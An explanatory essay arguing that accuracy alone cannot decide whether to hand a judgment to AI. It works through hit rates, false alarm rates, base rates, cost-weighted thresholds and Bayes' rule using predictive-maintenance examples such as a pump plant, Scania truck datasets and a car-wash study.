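# Why accuracy alone cannot decide whether to hand a judgment to AI

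## What an accuracy comparison measures

Accuracy is the share of judgments that are correct. An organisation deciding whether to hand a judgment to an AI system often starts by giving the AI and people the same cases and counting how many each gets right. Researchers also rely on accuracy. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reports a review, done with a language model, of 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them, the machine-learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, with a share above 50% at both.

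Whichever scores higher on that count may not do the job better, because the count leaves out how much harm each kind of mistake does, how rare the event is, whether mistakes come in clusters, and how people react to what the AI shows them. Industrial plants are a good place to study these factors because mistakes there cost money.

Crews repair most heavy equipment either on a fixed schedule or after it breaks. With predictive maintenance, sensors track things like vibration and temperature, software uses the readings to identify machines that are probably close to failing, and crews repair those. The US Department of Defense spends about $90 billion a year maintaining its weapon systems, mostly in the two older ways. According to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit for the US Congress, forecasting could spare crews premature maintenance and prevent accidents.

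Industrial alarms are an older technology with a similar purpose. Operators in the control room of a refinery or chemical works watch instruments, listen for warning signals and shut equipment down in an emergency. According to *When is an alarm not an alarm*, by the safety consultancy exida, the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 both define an alarm as a sound or visible signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction, a process deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, adds that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

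Strictly, a forecast that a pump's bearing will fail within the week is often an alert rather than an alarm. IEC 62682 uses "alert" for a condition that someone can evaluate when time allows, according to the definitions in OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms*. Engineers who write about predictive maintenance mostly ignore the distinction and use "alarm" and "false alarm" for both, which doesn't change the arithmetic.

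### The four outcomes

When a human or machine judges whether a pump is sound or about to fail, there are four possible outcomes. Flagging a pump that is about to fail is a hit, and passing it as sound is a miss. Passing a sound pump is a correct rejection, and flagging it is a false alarm. Accuracy counts hits and correct rejections together as correct judgments, without distinguishing between them.

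In a laboratory experiment reported in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 university students steer a simulated surveillance drone while checking photographs for human figures, which counted as threats. On each of 100 trials, an automated aid announced "danger" or "safe". It had 21 hits, 11 misses, 59 correct rejections and 9 false alarms, so its accuracy was 80%.

Three other numbers describe the same aid much better:

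- The **hit rate** is the share of real failures or threats that the judge catches. There were 32 threats and the aid caught 21, so its hit rate was 66%.
- The **false alarm rate** is the share of sound or safe cases that the judge wrongly flags. Here it was 9 out of 68, or 13%.
- The **base rate** is the share of all cases that really are failures or threats. Here it was 32%. (Schuler and Yang set out to make it 30%.)

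The false alarm rate and the share of alarms that turn out to be false are easy to confuse, but they can differ greatly when failures are rare.

Two aids that both score 80% can make very different errors. A second aid that caught all 32 threats but raised 20 false alarms would also have got 80 of the 100 trials right. The difference would matter a lot to anyone guarding something valuable, but they couldn't detect it from the accuracy figure.

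Most classifiers produce a score, such as an estimated probability of failure, and a person or a setting fixes the **threshold**, the score above which the system raises an alarm. An ordinary plant alarm works the same way, with a "setpoint" such as the pressure or temperature that triggers it. Lowering the threshold catches more real failures but also flags more sound machines. The same AI can therefore have different hit rates and accuracies, depending on the threshold.

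### Accuracy as a weighted average

These quantities fit together in a simple identity:

accuracy = base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false alarm rate)

The first term is the share of all cases that are failing and judged correctly, which is the base rate times the hit rate. The second is the share that are sound and judged correctly, which is the proportion of sound cases times the proportion of those that raise no false alarm. For the drone aid, the terms are 0.21 and 0.59, which add up to its 80% accuracy.

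Now for an illustration with invented numbers. A plant has 1,000 pumps, and every week somebody or something judges each of them. In an average week 2 pumps are about to fail, so the base rate is 0.2%. The plant's inspectors have a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 3%. An AI is on offer with two thresholds. At its quiet setting it has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. At its sensitive setting it has 90% and 4%. In an average week this gives:

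| | Failures caught (of 2) | Failures missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 1.6 | 0.4 | 29.9 | 97.0% |
| AI, quiet setting | 1.2 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 99.4% |
| AI, sensitive setting | 1.8 | 0.2 | 39.9 | 96.0% |

The AI at its quiet setting is the most accurate of the three options by a clear margin, but it misses roughly 42 failing pumps a year, twice as many as the inspectors, who miss about 21. The AI at its sensitive setting misses about 10 a year but is the least accurate.

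The reason is that, with a base rate of 0.2%, accuracy gives the hit rate a weight of 0.002 and performance on sound pumps a weight of 0.998. If the inspectors went from spotting 80% of failing pumps to spotting all of them, their accuracy would rise by only 0.04 percentage points. If they instead cut their false alarm rate from 3% to 2%, it would rise by about one point. The Institution of Engineering and Technology notes in a blog post on predictive maintenance that, where failures are rare, a model that always predicts "no failure" will have very high accuracy and no value. In the pump plant, that model would have the highest accuracy of all, at 99.8%.

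Nobody chose those weights because they reflect what matters at the plant. They are just the proportions of failing and sound pumps among the cases somebody happened to count. Change the mix and the weights change with it. Suppose the plant's engineers, wanting enough failures to test on, put together a test set in which half the pumps are failing. The inspectors now score 88.5%, the quiet AI 79.8% and the sensitive AI 93.0%. That is the previous ranking turned upside down, though every hit rate and false alarm rate is exactly what it was. (The full reversal sets in once more than one pump in nine in the test set is failing.)

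### When the more accurate option is also the better one

None of this makes accuracy a bad measure in itself. There are conditions under which it ranks options correctly, and it helps to spell them out. Suppose every mistake costs the same amount, *k*. Then judging *N* cases costs, in total,

loss = *k* × *N* × (1 − accuracy)

and the more accurate option is the cheaper one, always. But that line of algebra needs four things to be true.

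**Both kinds of error must be equally harmful.** Otherwise there is no single *k*. Flores, Schiff and colleagues show that accuracy is a special case of a more general loss formula, one that weights both errors equally. They point out that in criminal sentencing this would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally harmful. If the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the pumps scored at 30% really do fail, the threshold that maximises accuracy is 50%. An engineer who tuned the pump AI for accuracy would therefore keep running a pump that had a 45% chance of imminent failure, which hardly any maintenance manager would do on purpose.

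**An accuracy comparison must use the base rate of real use.** Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, warn that comparing accuracies from samples with different shares of sick patients is generally not meaningful. In medicine, developers often deliberately train scoring systems on a more even mix of sick and healthy people than a clinic will see. If a system's hit rate and false alarm rate don't change with the base rate, its accuracy in real use can be calculated from those two rates and the real base rate. But the rates may change. A plant with older pumps, for example, may have different kinds of failure as well as more failures, and then the hit rate has to be measured again.

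**Losses must add up.** Two misses have to be exactly twice as bad as one, and the right decision on one pump can't depend on the decisions about the others. Either condition can fail. If a pump has a standby, missing a failure in one of the pair may do little harm, while missing both in the same week stops the line. Limited capacity also makes decisions depend on each other. Flores, Schiff and colleagues give the example of intensive-care beds, which are fixed in number, so the decision about each patient depends on the other patients. In the pump plant, the AI at its sensitive setting flags about 42 pumps a week. If the crew can open only ten, how much the flags help depends on whether the failing pumps are among the ten.

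**An accuracy comparison assumes that people act on the AI's output.** Under the identity, a hit counts as soon as the AI flags a failing pump, but the plant gains only if somebody then repairs it. In the first 25 trials of the drone experiment, participants reported a threat without looking at the photographs after an average of 29% of the aid's alarms. The figure rose to 54% in the last 25 trials. After the other alarms, they checked first or did not report a threat. Some of that checking was probably sensible, since three in ten of the alarms were false, but the aid's 80% accuracy was still not the accuracy of the aid and the person together.

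### Three ways to hand over a judgment

How much that last condition matters depends on what "handing over" means, and people use the phrase for quite different arrangements.

In the simplest one, the AI replaces the person. Its flag opens a work order directly, and nobody checks the pumps it passes. Here the side-by-side comparison describes the choice, since the AI's hits and misses become the plant's. If the first three conditions held, the plant could decide by accuracy alone.

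Alternatively, the AI raises alarms and a person decides what to do about them, as is normal for alarm systems in hazardous plants. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the British regulator HSE, describes a chain that runs from a sensor and its signal, through an operator response that is explicitly not automated, to the valve or switch the operator uses to make the plant safe. A failure anywhere in the chain loses the benefit, so a system can protect the plant badly even if its detector has an excellent hit rate. The person also mostly looks where the alarm points, so pumps that the AI passes may get no human attention at all. In that case, the faults it misses go uncaught, just as they would if it had replaced the inspectors.

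In the third arrangement, the AI gives advice. An inspector listens to the bearing, forms a view, and only then sees the AI's score. Having both assess every pump should help, but how much depends on what information each of them used. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who holds some private information and receives a signal from an AI before acting. Whether the person alone, the AI alone or the person with the AI's advice decides best depends on how much their information overlaps and whether the person allows for the overlap. If the inspector and the AI both relied on the same vibration reading, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

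The boundaries between these arrangements can be blurry, partly because the usual label for the last two, "human in the loop", covers nearly anything. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase hides the design questions that matter, such as whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the person forms a view, and whether the machine acts unless somebody stops it or waits for an instruction. Two plants could use the same pump AI with the same threshold and still end up with different numbers of broken pumps because they answered those questions differently. When the AI advises an inspector, the plant needs to know how often the inspector is right after seeing the score. It can't work that out from the AI's accuracy and the inspector's accuracy, so it has to run the arrangement and count the correct judgments.

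## When a missed failure costs more than a false alarm

In maintenance, a false alarm usually takes up some of a mechanic's time, while a missed failure can let a pump seize and stop a production line. Adding up the cost of each kind of mistake is therefore a fairer way to compare human and AI judgment than accuracy, which weights both mistakes equally.

The **expected cost** of a way of judging is the average cost of each kind of error times how often it occurs, added up. For a single case, that is:

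expected cost = base rate × (1 − hit rate) × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

With equal costs, this ranks options exactly as accuracy does.

Go back to the illustration with 1,000 pumps, and suppose that a miss costs the plant 100,000 and a false alarm 500. If the crew acts on every alarm, an average week looks like this:

| | Cost of misses | Cost of false alarms | Total | Accuracy |
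|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 40,000 | 14,970 | 54,970 | 97.0% |
| AI, quiet setting | 80,000 | 2,495 | 82,495 | 99.4% |
| AI, sensitive setting | 20,000 | 19,960 | 39,960 | 96.0% |

The least accurate option is the cheapest, and the most accurate costs more than twice as much. A model that always predicts "no failure" would be 99.8% accurate and cost 200,000 a week. This comparison depends heavily on the crew acting on every alarm, because people who get many false alarms often stop responding to them.

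### Where to set the threshold

Prices also settle how likely a failure has to be before it is worth acting. Take one pump that will fail with probability *p*. Call the cost of a false alarm *F* and the cost of a miss *M*. Checking the pump wastes money only if it is sound, so checking costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average. Leaving it alone costs *p* × *M* on average. Checking is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

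and rearranging gives the threshold rule: act when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

For the pumps, the threshold is 500 / 100,500, or about 0.5%, so the crew should open a pump that has a one-in-two-hundred chance of failing. The formula gives the 50% threshold of an accuracy-tuned AI only if *F* and *M* are equal. At the plant's prices, leaving a pump running with a 45% chance of failure means accepting an average loss of 45,000 to avoid one of 275.

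The rule assumes that the AI's probabilities are accurate. If pumps scored at 0.3% actually fail 3% of the time, the plant will leave many running that it should open. The rule also assumes that the mechanic will find and fix the fault in time and won't damage a sound pump by opening it, and that the cost of a missed failure and the cost of a false alarm are each the same for every pump. Finally, it treats each decision as the only chance to check a pump, although one that narrowly misses a check this week will be considered again next week.

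Finally, the rule prices a correct repair at zero. Real repairs cost money, and if a caught failure costs *R*, the threshold becomes

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M* − *R*)

The threshold depends on how much the plant saves by catching a failure rather than missing it. If a planned pump repair costs 20,000, the threshold rises only from 0.50% to 0.62%, but it rises much further if early warning saves little.

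*Cost-Sensitive Learning for Predictive Maintenance* (Spiegel, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from IBM, using failure records for 15,924 devices and realistic but artificial costs. A breakdown cost $99 for the ticket, the service work and the downtime. Predicting it saved $44, the cost of the ticket and of the downtime while a technician travelled, so a caught failure still cost $55. A false alarm also cost $55, because the technician serviced a healthy device. The formula puts the threshold at 55/99, or about 0.56, and the paper's cost-based tuning selected a cutoff of 0.62.

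Leaving out the cost of a correct repair would have given a cutoff of 55/154, or about 0.36. By coincidence, the same cutoff maximised the F1-score, a popular measure that averages the hit rate with the share of alarms that are true. At that cutoff, a week of predictive maintenance cost $107,404 more than waiting for breakdowns, while the cutoff of 0.62 saved $21,483. Accounting for costs can therefore mean raising fewer alarms, as it did here.

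### Scania's 2016 challenge

The pump prices are invented, but the Swedish truck maker Scania has published real data along with a price list. For a contest at a 2016 data-analysis conference, it released records from trucks in everyday use and asked contestants to predict which trucks were about to have a component fail in the air pressure system, which supplies compressed air for braking and gear changes. Scania's *IDA2016Challenge* (2017) sets a cost of 10 for each needless check by a mechanic and 500 for each faulty truck that a model misses. At those prices, the threshold rule is to check any truck with more than about a 2% chance of a fault (10/510). Under the contest rules, *IDA 2016 Challenge*, the prize for the best result went to the entry with the lowest total cost, whatever its accuracy.

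Contestants had to classify 16,000 test trucks, of which 375 were faulty (Beikmohammadi et al., 2024, *A Cost-Sensitive Transformer Model for Prognostics Under Highly Imbalanced Industrial Data*). Scania published the errors and costs of the top three entries, and the accuracies are calculated from those errors. The last two rows are policies that need no model.

| | False alarms | Misses | Cost | Accuracy |
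|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and Nascimento | 542 | 9 | 9,920 | 96.6% |
| Gondek, Hafner and Sampson | 490 | 12 | 10,900 | 96.9% |
| Garnaik and colleagues | 398 | 15 | 11,480 | 97.4% |
| Check no truck | 0 | 375 | 187,500 | 97.7% |
| Check every truck | 15,625 | 0 | 156,250 | 2.3% |

Of the three entries, the most accurate had the highest cost and the least accurate had the lowest. Checking no trucks is more accurate than any of them but costs 19 times as much as the winning entry. Checking every truck is wrong 98 times in 100, yet it costs less than checking none.

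Costa and Nascimento (2016), in *IDA 2016 Industrial Challenge*, reported that their best classifier cost 92.56% less than classifying at random. Their entry also cost 94% less than checking every truck, which Scania could do without any model. The models therefore saved a great deal, but the differences between them were small. Two more missed failures would have put Costa and Nascimento behind Gondek, Hafner and Sampson.

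The ranking also depends on the share of trucks that are faulty. The "sound" trucks in these data had failures too, but in parts unrelated to the air system, so the 2.3% share of faulty trucks comes from a set of broken-down vehicles, not a fleet on the road. If fewer than about 1.1% of trucks had been faulty, and hit rates and false alarm rates had stayed the same, the entry by Garnaik and colleagues, which had the fewest false alarms, would have cost the least.

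### Pricing a warning that comes too late

Two prices can't distinguish a warning a month ahead from a warning an hour ahead. Scania's next dataset can. It covers an engine part that the company calls only Component X, in a fleet of 33,641 trucks, and Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) describe it in *SCANIA Component X dataset*. A model has to say how close each truck is to failure, in five bands of "time steps", a unit of use that conceals the real dates. Experts at Scania then set a price for every combination of truth and prediction:

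| Actual steps to failure | Predicted: over 48 | 48–24 | 24–12 | 12–6 | under 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 48 (healthy) | 0 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 48–24 | 200 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 24–12 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| 12–6 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 7 |
| Under 6 | 500 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 0 |

The top row gives the costs of needless checks. The other numbers above the diagonal are for warnings that come too early, and those below it are for warnings that come too late or not at all. Kharazian and colleagues explain that a late or missed warning can lead to a breakdown or an expensive change to the customer's transport plans.

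With these costs, predicting one of the middle bands almost never makes sense. Suppose a truck is either healthy or within six steps of failure. Predicting "12–6" instead of "under 6" saves 1 if the truck is healthy and costs 200 if it isn't, so it lowers the expected cost only when the chance of failure is below 0.5%. But whenever that chance is below about 2%, predicting "healthy" has the lowest expected cost. In *Two-Stage LightGBM Framework for Cost-Sensitive Prediction of Impending Failures of Component X*, Kim and Kim (2026) report that their model recognised almost none of the trucks in the three middle bands, which they attribute to the cost matrix.

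Accuracy looks like an even worse measure in these results than in 2016. Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, tested their best model on 5,045 trucks, 142 of which were within 48 steps of failure. It put only 35.8% of the trucks in the right band, and its errors cost 37,733. Calling every truck healthy would have been 97.2% accurate, but the errors would have cost 56,100.

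Sending every truck to the workshop as urgent would have cost 49,671. Dimidov and colleagues list exactly the same cost for a model that Carpentier and colleagues published in 2024, so that model had probably learned to label every truck urgent.

Kim and Kim report the lowest total cost of these, 36,314. Their model put 77% of the trucks nearest to failure in the most urgent band, while the model by Dimidov and colleagues, which had a higher total cost, put 85% (51 of 60) there. A model with a lower total cost can therefore miss more of the trucks that most urgently need attention.

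The model that Dimidov and colleagues built had low accuracy mostly because it flagged 3,275 trucks, about two in three, when only 128 of them were close to failure. They concede that this many false alarms turns predictive maintenance back into a kind of preventive maintenance, with mechanics checking trucks whether or not they need it. At Scania's prices, nearly every truck is worth checking by default, so the model's value comes from the 1,770 trucks it cleared, 14 of which were close to failure.

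It would be a mistake to conclude that low accuracy is a good sign. Yang and Iqbal (2025), in *Cost-Optimised Machine Learning Model Comparison for Predictive Maintenance*, trained a random forest (a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees) on the same dataset in two ways. One version reached 97% accuracy by calling nearly every truck healthy. It cost 8.59 per truck, compared with 8.62 for a rule that calls all of them healthy, so its accuracy bought almost nothing. The other version, which they trained on data with artificial extra failures, was 56% accurate and cost about a fifth more in total. It was wrong more often and in expensive ways. (The costs here don't line up with the totals above, because Yang and Iqbal's all-healthy rule costs much less per truck than it does on the test set that Dimidov and colleagues used.)

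Kharazian and colleagues say they altered the repair rates before publication to protect confidential information, so none of these totals shows what Scania would save.

### Building the costs into the model

**Cost-sensitive learning** methods account for the costs of errors when building a classifier. *Predict then optimize or predict and optimize* groups these methods by when they act. Before training, an engineer can resample, reweight or relabel the examples. During training, the algorithm can minimise an objective that includes the costs. After training, the engineer can move the decision threshold.

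Moving the decision threshold is the easiest way to account for unequal costs, and the manual for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, gives a worked example in *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*. The online textbook chapter *Cost-Sensitive Learning* points out that this method is provably the best when the model's probabilities are correct, and that it lets one model serve users with quite different costs. When failures are rare, however, the model may learn too little about failing machines for any threshold to separate them well from sound ones, and the costs then have to be included in training.

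Engineers often combine weighted training with a threshold chosen by cost. Kim and Kim gave trucks in rarer and more severe bands more weight in training, then chose a threshold by cost. *Cost-Sensitive Deep Learning for Scania Component X* reduces the five bands to "healthy" and "at risk", then uses Scania's price list to choose the threshold.

A supplier who tunes an AI system's alarm threshold for accuracy before delivery has decided for the customer that a miss is no worse than a false alarm. A plant can choose a different threshold if the supplier provides the risk scores as well as the alarms, plus the hit rate and false alarm rate at several thresholds.

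### When the costs are guesses

An obvious objection to weighting errors by cost is that nobody knows the true costs, while accuracy requires no made-up figures. Scania's costs of 10 for a false alarm and 500 for a missed failure are round numbers that look like rough estimates. A plant can count its misses, but the cost of each one depends on what else was happening that day. Whoever sets the figure can therefore influence which option comes out ahead.

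Ranking options by accuracy assumes that a missed failure costs exactly as much as a false alarm. For most machines, that is a worse estimate than any a maintenance manager would make. A plant rarely needs to know the exact relative cost, only whether it is above or below a break-even point.

For the pumps, the inspectors miss 0.4 fewer failures a week than the quiet AI but raise about 25 more false alarms, so they are cheaper only if a miss costs more than about 62 false alarms (24.95 / 0.4). By the same calculation, the sensitive AI is cheaper than the inspectors when a miss costs more than about 50 false alarms, and cheaper than the quiet AI when it costs more than about 58. The quiet AI is therefore the cheapest option below about 58 and the sensitive AI above it, and the inspectors are never the cheapest. In the illustration, a miss costs as much as 200 false alarms. Even if that guess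 were three times too high, the sensitive AI would still be the cheapest.

The result of Scania's contest depends even less on the exact cost ratio. The entry by Costa and Nascimento has the lowest total cost of the five in the table as long as a miss costs between 24 and about 1,676 times as much as a needless check, and Scania's ratio is 50.

Wang, Li and Shi (2026), in *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets*, turn the same idea into a formula. Let κ be the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, and *V* the share of alarms that are true. For each real fault, a detector raises (hit rate) true alarms and (hit rate) × (1 − *V*) / *V* false ones, and it misses (1 − hit rate). Measured in units of one miss, the cost per real fault is

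cost = κ × hit rate × (1 − *V*) / *V* + (1 − hit rate)

Wang and colleagues trained detectors on vibration data from one bearing and tested them on a bearing of another type. The detector they propose had the best F1-score, 0.830, against 0.822 for the strongest rival. The new detector raised almost no false alarms but caught 71% of the faulty stretches of data, while the rival caught 74%. By the formula, the new detector costs less than the rival only if κ is above 0.52, meaning that a miss costs less than about two false alarms. That may be true where an inspection stops production. At a ratio anything like Scania's, the rival costs less despite its lower F1-score. Wang and colleagues call the calculation illustrative. It comes from one pair of bearings on a test rig, and it counts a cost for every fraction of a second in which the detector misses a fault, while in a real plant the timing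 of the first alarm matters most.

In *Economic Perspective on Algorithm Selection for Predictive Maintenance* (2019), Fabri, Oberländer and colleagues worked with a European company that builds and runs car washes. They priced all four possible outcomes of a prediction, including a correctly predicted failure. A technician's visit cost about 64 euros for travel and diagnosis, a repair cost 5,000, and an unforeseen breakdown added a contractual penalty of 6,000. Over a test set with 100 failures, waiting for breakdowns would have cost 1.1 million euros. A neural network caught every failure but cost more than 32 million, nearly all of it for false alarms. A control chart, a much simpler statistical method, also caught every failure and cost about 664,000 once they had tuned its threshold for cost.

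They then varied the two prices they trusted least, travel and the penalty. If the penalty was 20,000 euros or more, the control chart stayed the cheapest method at every travel price they tried. At a penalty of 6,000 euros, another method was cheaper when travel cost 5 euros per kilometre, and waiting for breakdowns was the cheapest at 10 euros per kilometre, as might happen if technicians had to fly in by helicopter. With no penalty, waiting was always the cheapest. A manager who can't say whether the penalty is closer to 6,000 or 20,000 euros can use a grid of results like this to see whether the difference would change the choice of method.

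If the plausible prices lie on both sides of a break-even point, the calculation can't settle the choice, and the plant has to find out more about its costs. The error counts are uncertain too. Fabri and colleagues had only three real failures and made the other 97 by copying those and adding random noise, so their hit rates are much less certain than a table of euro amounts makes them look.

### Harms that resist a price

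The air pressure system in Scania's 2016 data helps to stop the truck, but the cost of 500 for a miss covers only a possible roadside breakdown. The contest material gives no cost for a collision. Fabri and colleagues likewise left the car-wash company's reputation out of their calculations to keep them simple. Harms that are hard to price are easiest to leave out, but this has the same effect as setting their cost to zero.

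One alternative is to set a minimum share of failures that must be caught. Kim and Kim chose their first threshold to minimise cost, but only among thresholds that caught more than 95% of the failing trucks in their training data. An organisation can set a similar minimum for failures that could kill somebody, without putting a price on a life, and then choose the cheapest option that meets it. It still has to compare costs, because checking every truck meets any minimum, and so did the neural network that cost 32 million euros.

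But a floor still implies a price for a missed fault, without stating it. Going from the entry by Costa and Nascimento to checking every truck would mean 15,083 more needless checks to catch 9 more faults, or about 16,800 per fault at Scania's prices. Suppose, for illustration, that one missed fault in 1,000 causes a death. Then choosing the model over checking every truck means declining to spend roughly 16 million per death avoided. That may be reasonable, since the same money might save more lives in driver training or better tyres. But it is still a decision about the value of lives, and the people who would have to defend it should probably see the number.

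However, the people who see the expected cost may not be the ones at risk. Expected cost adds up losses regardless of who suffers them, but in practice it includes the losses that reach whoever sets the prices. The car-wash company's contracts set a 6,000-euro penalty for a breakdown, whatever the fuel station loses. The Component X prices allow for the trouble a late warning causes the haulage customer, but neither of Scania's price lists includes harm to other drivers on the road.

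## When failures are rare

At the pump plant a miss costs 200 times as much as a false alarm, so the crew should open a pump on fairly slight evidence. It should also expect to find nothing wrong most of the time, because in an average week only 2 of the 1,000 pumps are about to fail.

In an average week, the inspectors flag 1.6 of the 2 failing pumps (80%) and 29.9 of the 998 sound ones (3%), so only about one flagged pump in twenty is failing. The AI flags 6.2 pumps at its quiet setting, of which 1.2 are failing, and 41.7 at its sensitive setting, of which 1.8 are failing.

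The **predictive value** of an alarm is the probability that it is true. Here it is 5.1% for the inspectors, 19.4% for the quiet AI and 4.3% for the sensitive AI. Even competent inspectors get a low figure because the plant has 499 sound pumps for every failing one, so false alarms on 3% of the sound pumps far outnumber true alarms on 80% of the failing ones.

The general formula is Bayes' rule:

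predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

The top is the share of all pumps that are failing and flagged, and the bottom is the share that are flagged at all. For the inspectors, that is 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.0299), or 5.1%. The same rule is easier to use with odds:

odds that an alarm is true = odds of failure × (hit rate / false alarm rate)

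An inspector's flag multiplies the odds of failure by about 27 (80% / 3%), raising them from 1:499 to roughly 1:19. For half of all flags to be true, the multiplier would have to be 499, so inspectors who still caught 80% of failures would need to cut their false alarm rate from 3% to 0.16%. If they instead caught every failure but kept the 3% false alarm rate, the share of flags that are true would rise only from 5.1% to 6.3%.

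Most people have poor intuition about rare events. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Among 10,000 people, the test will flag the one sick person and about 100 healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson also found this surprising.

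Because failures are rare, a pump that gets no flag is almost always sound. Of the pumps that the inspectors pass, 99.96% are sound, but so are 99.8% of all pumps. The drop in risk is more informative. A pass from the inspectors lowers the risk of failure from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 2,400, compared with about 1 in 1,200 for the quiet AI and 1 in 4,800 for the sensitive AI.

### Test sets with too many failures

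A plant with 2 failures a week needs about a year to collect 100 of them, so engineers who want to test a detector usually go looking for failures and end up with far more than the plant's own share. The pump example has already shown that a test set with equal numbers of failing and sound pumps turns the accuracy ranking upside down. The effect on predictive value is different:

| | True alarms, half the pumps failing | True alarms, plant's own mix |
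|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 96.4% | 5.1% |
| AI, quiet setting | 99.2% | 19.4% |
| AI, sensitive setting | 95.7% | 4.3% |

The predictive values fall sharply, but their order stays the same because it depends only on the ratio of hit rate to false alarm rate. A supplier could truthfully report that 96% of the sensitive AI's alarms were true in testing, yet the crew would find a fault behind only 4% of its alarms in use.

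A published test of wind turbine monitoring has the same difficulty. Saputra and Marhadi (2020), in *On Automatic Fault Diagnosis in Wind Turbine Condition Monitoring*, compared the diagnoses of their employer's vibration software with what inspectors found in 24 turbines. Of the 169 diagnoses, 42 concerned real faults. The software raised 42 alarms, 41 of them correct, and missed one fault, so its accuracy was 98.8%.

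But a quarter of the cases were faults. If the real share were 1 in 500, as at the pump plant, the same hit rate and false alarm rate would make only about 20% of the alarms true. Even that figure is uncertain, because it rests on a single false alarm among 127 sound cases. The 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 0.02% to 4.3%, so the share of alarms that are true could be anywhere between 4% and 91%. A test meant to support a claim about rare failures needs a great many sound machines, which are easier to collect than faulty ones.

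Most laboratory studies of how people respond to alarms are also far from plant conditions. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had 60 students look for a digit in blurred images after seeing a red or green cue. Half the images contained the digit, and between 75% and 95% of the red cues were true. In the drone experiment, 70% of the aid's alarms were true, but at the pump plant's base rate about 1% would be.

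### How strong the evidence has to be

In odds, the cost rule is to open a pump when the odds of failure exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Bayes' rule gives those odds as the odds before anyone looked at the pump, times the **likelihood ratio** of the evidence, which is how many times more common that evidence is among failing pumps than among sound ones. Putting the two together gives a rule that covers both rarity and cost:

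raise an alarm when likelihood ratio > (odds against failure) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

For the pumps, the right-hand side is 499 × (500 / 100,000), or about 2.5. Suppose a certain vibration pattern appears in 30% of failing pumps and 10% of sound ones. Its likelihood ratio is 3, which is above 2.5, so the crew should open any pump that has it, even though the chance of finding a fault is only 0.6%.

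Rarity raises the bar, because the rarer failures are, the more of the suspicious readings come from sound pumps. An expensive miss lowers the bar, because it pays to open many sound pumps to find one that would have stopped the line. Which of them wins is a matter of arithmetic, and it can go either way:

| | Odds against failure | Cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss | Likelihood ratio needed |
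|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps | 499 | 1/200 | 2.5 |
| Scania's 2016 test trucks | 42 | 1/50 | 0.83 |
| Synthetic milling machines | 29 | 1/40 | 0.73 |

The machines in the last row come from *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (Dhande, Ma and colleagues, 2025), whose test set has 66 failures among 2,000 machines. A false alarm costs $500, a missed failure $25,000 and a caught failure $5,000, so catching a failure saves $20,000. A needed ratio below 1 means that the crew should check a machine unless the evidence is reassuring. Checking all 2,000 machines would cost $1,297,000, while checking none would cost $1,650,000. The needed ratio is also below 1 for Scania's trucks, which is why checking every truck was cheaper than checking none.

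The most damaging failures are often the rarest, and the effects of rarity and cost on the needed ratio can then cancel out. If pump failures became ten times rarer and ten times more expensive, the ratio would stay at 2.5, but only about 0.4% of the sensitive AI's alarms would be true, down from 4.3%. Opening the pumps would still be worth it by this calculation, which leaves out how such a low share of true alarms would affect the crew's willingness to respond.

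An alarm can therefore be useful even if its predictive value is low. At the pump plant's prices, an alarm pays for itself if it has more than a 0.5% chance of being true, and all three options are well above that.

Where early warning saves little, as with IBM's devices, even a high predictive value may not be enough. Ujval, a data scientist who writes about industrial machines, gives an invented example in *False Alarms can Erase the Value of your Predictive Maintenance Efforts*. A correct prediction saves $250, and a false one wastes $500 on parts and labour. If all 100 alarms are correct, the company saves $25,000. If 30 are false, it saves $2,500, and if about 33 are false, it saves nothing. Ujval adds that an alarm for the wrong fault costs double, because the technician replaces a healthy part and then has to return to replace the broken one.

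The likelihood-ratio rule also helps with AI systems trained on equal numbers of failing and sound machines. Such a system scores each machine as if half of all machines were failing. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in the training data, but at the pump plant the odds are 9 to 499, a 1.8% chance of failure. The engineers can either convert every score this way or start the alarm at a score of about 71%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.5. If they applied the 0.5% cutoff to the unconverted scores, the crew would open nearly every pump.

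### Judging more often

The plant judges each pump once a week. With sensors, an AI could judge each pump daily or hourly and give earlier warning. But each extra judgment of a sound pump is another chance of a false alarm, while the number of failures stays at 2 a week. If the quiet AI judged every pump daily with the same 0.5% false alarm rate, it would raise 35 false alarms a week instead of 5. Even if it caught both failing pumps, only about 5% of its alarms would be true. Judging hourly, it would raise about 840 false alarms a week.

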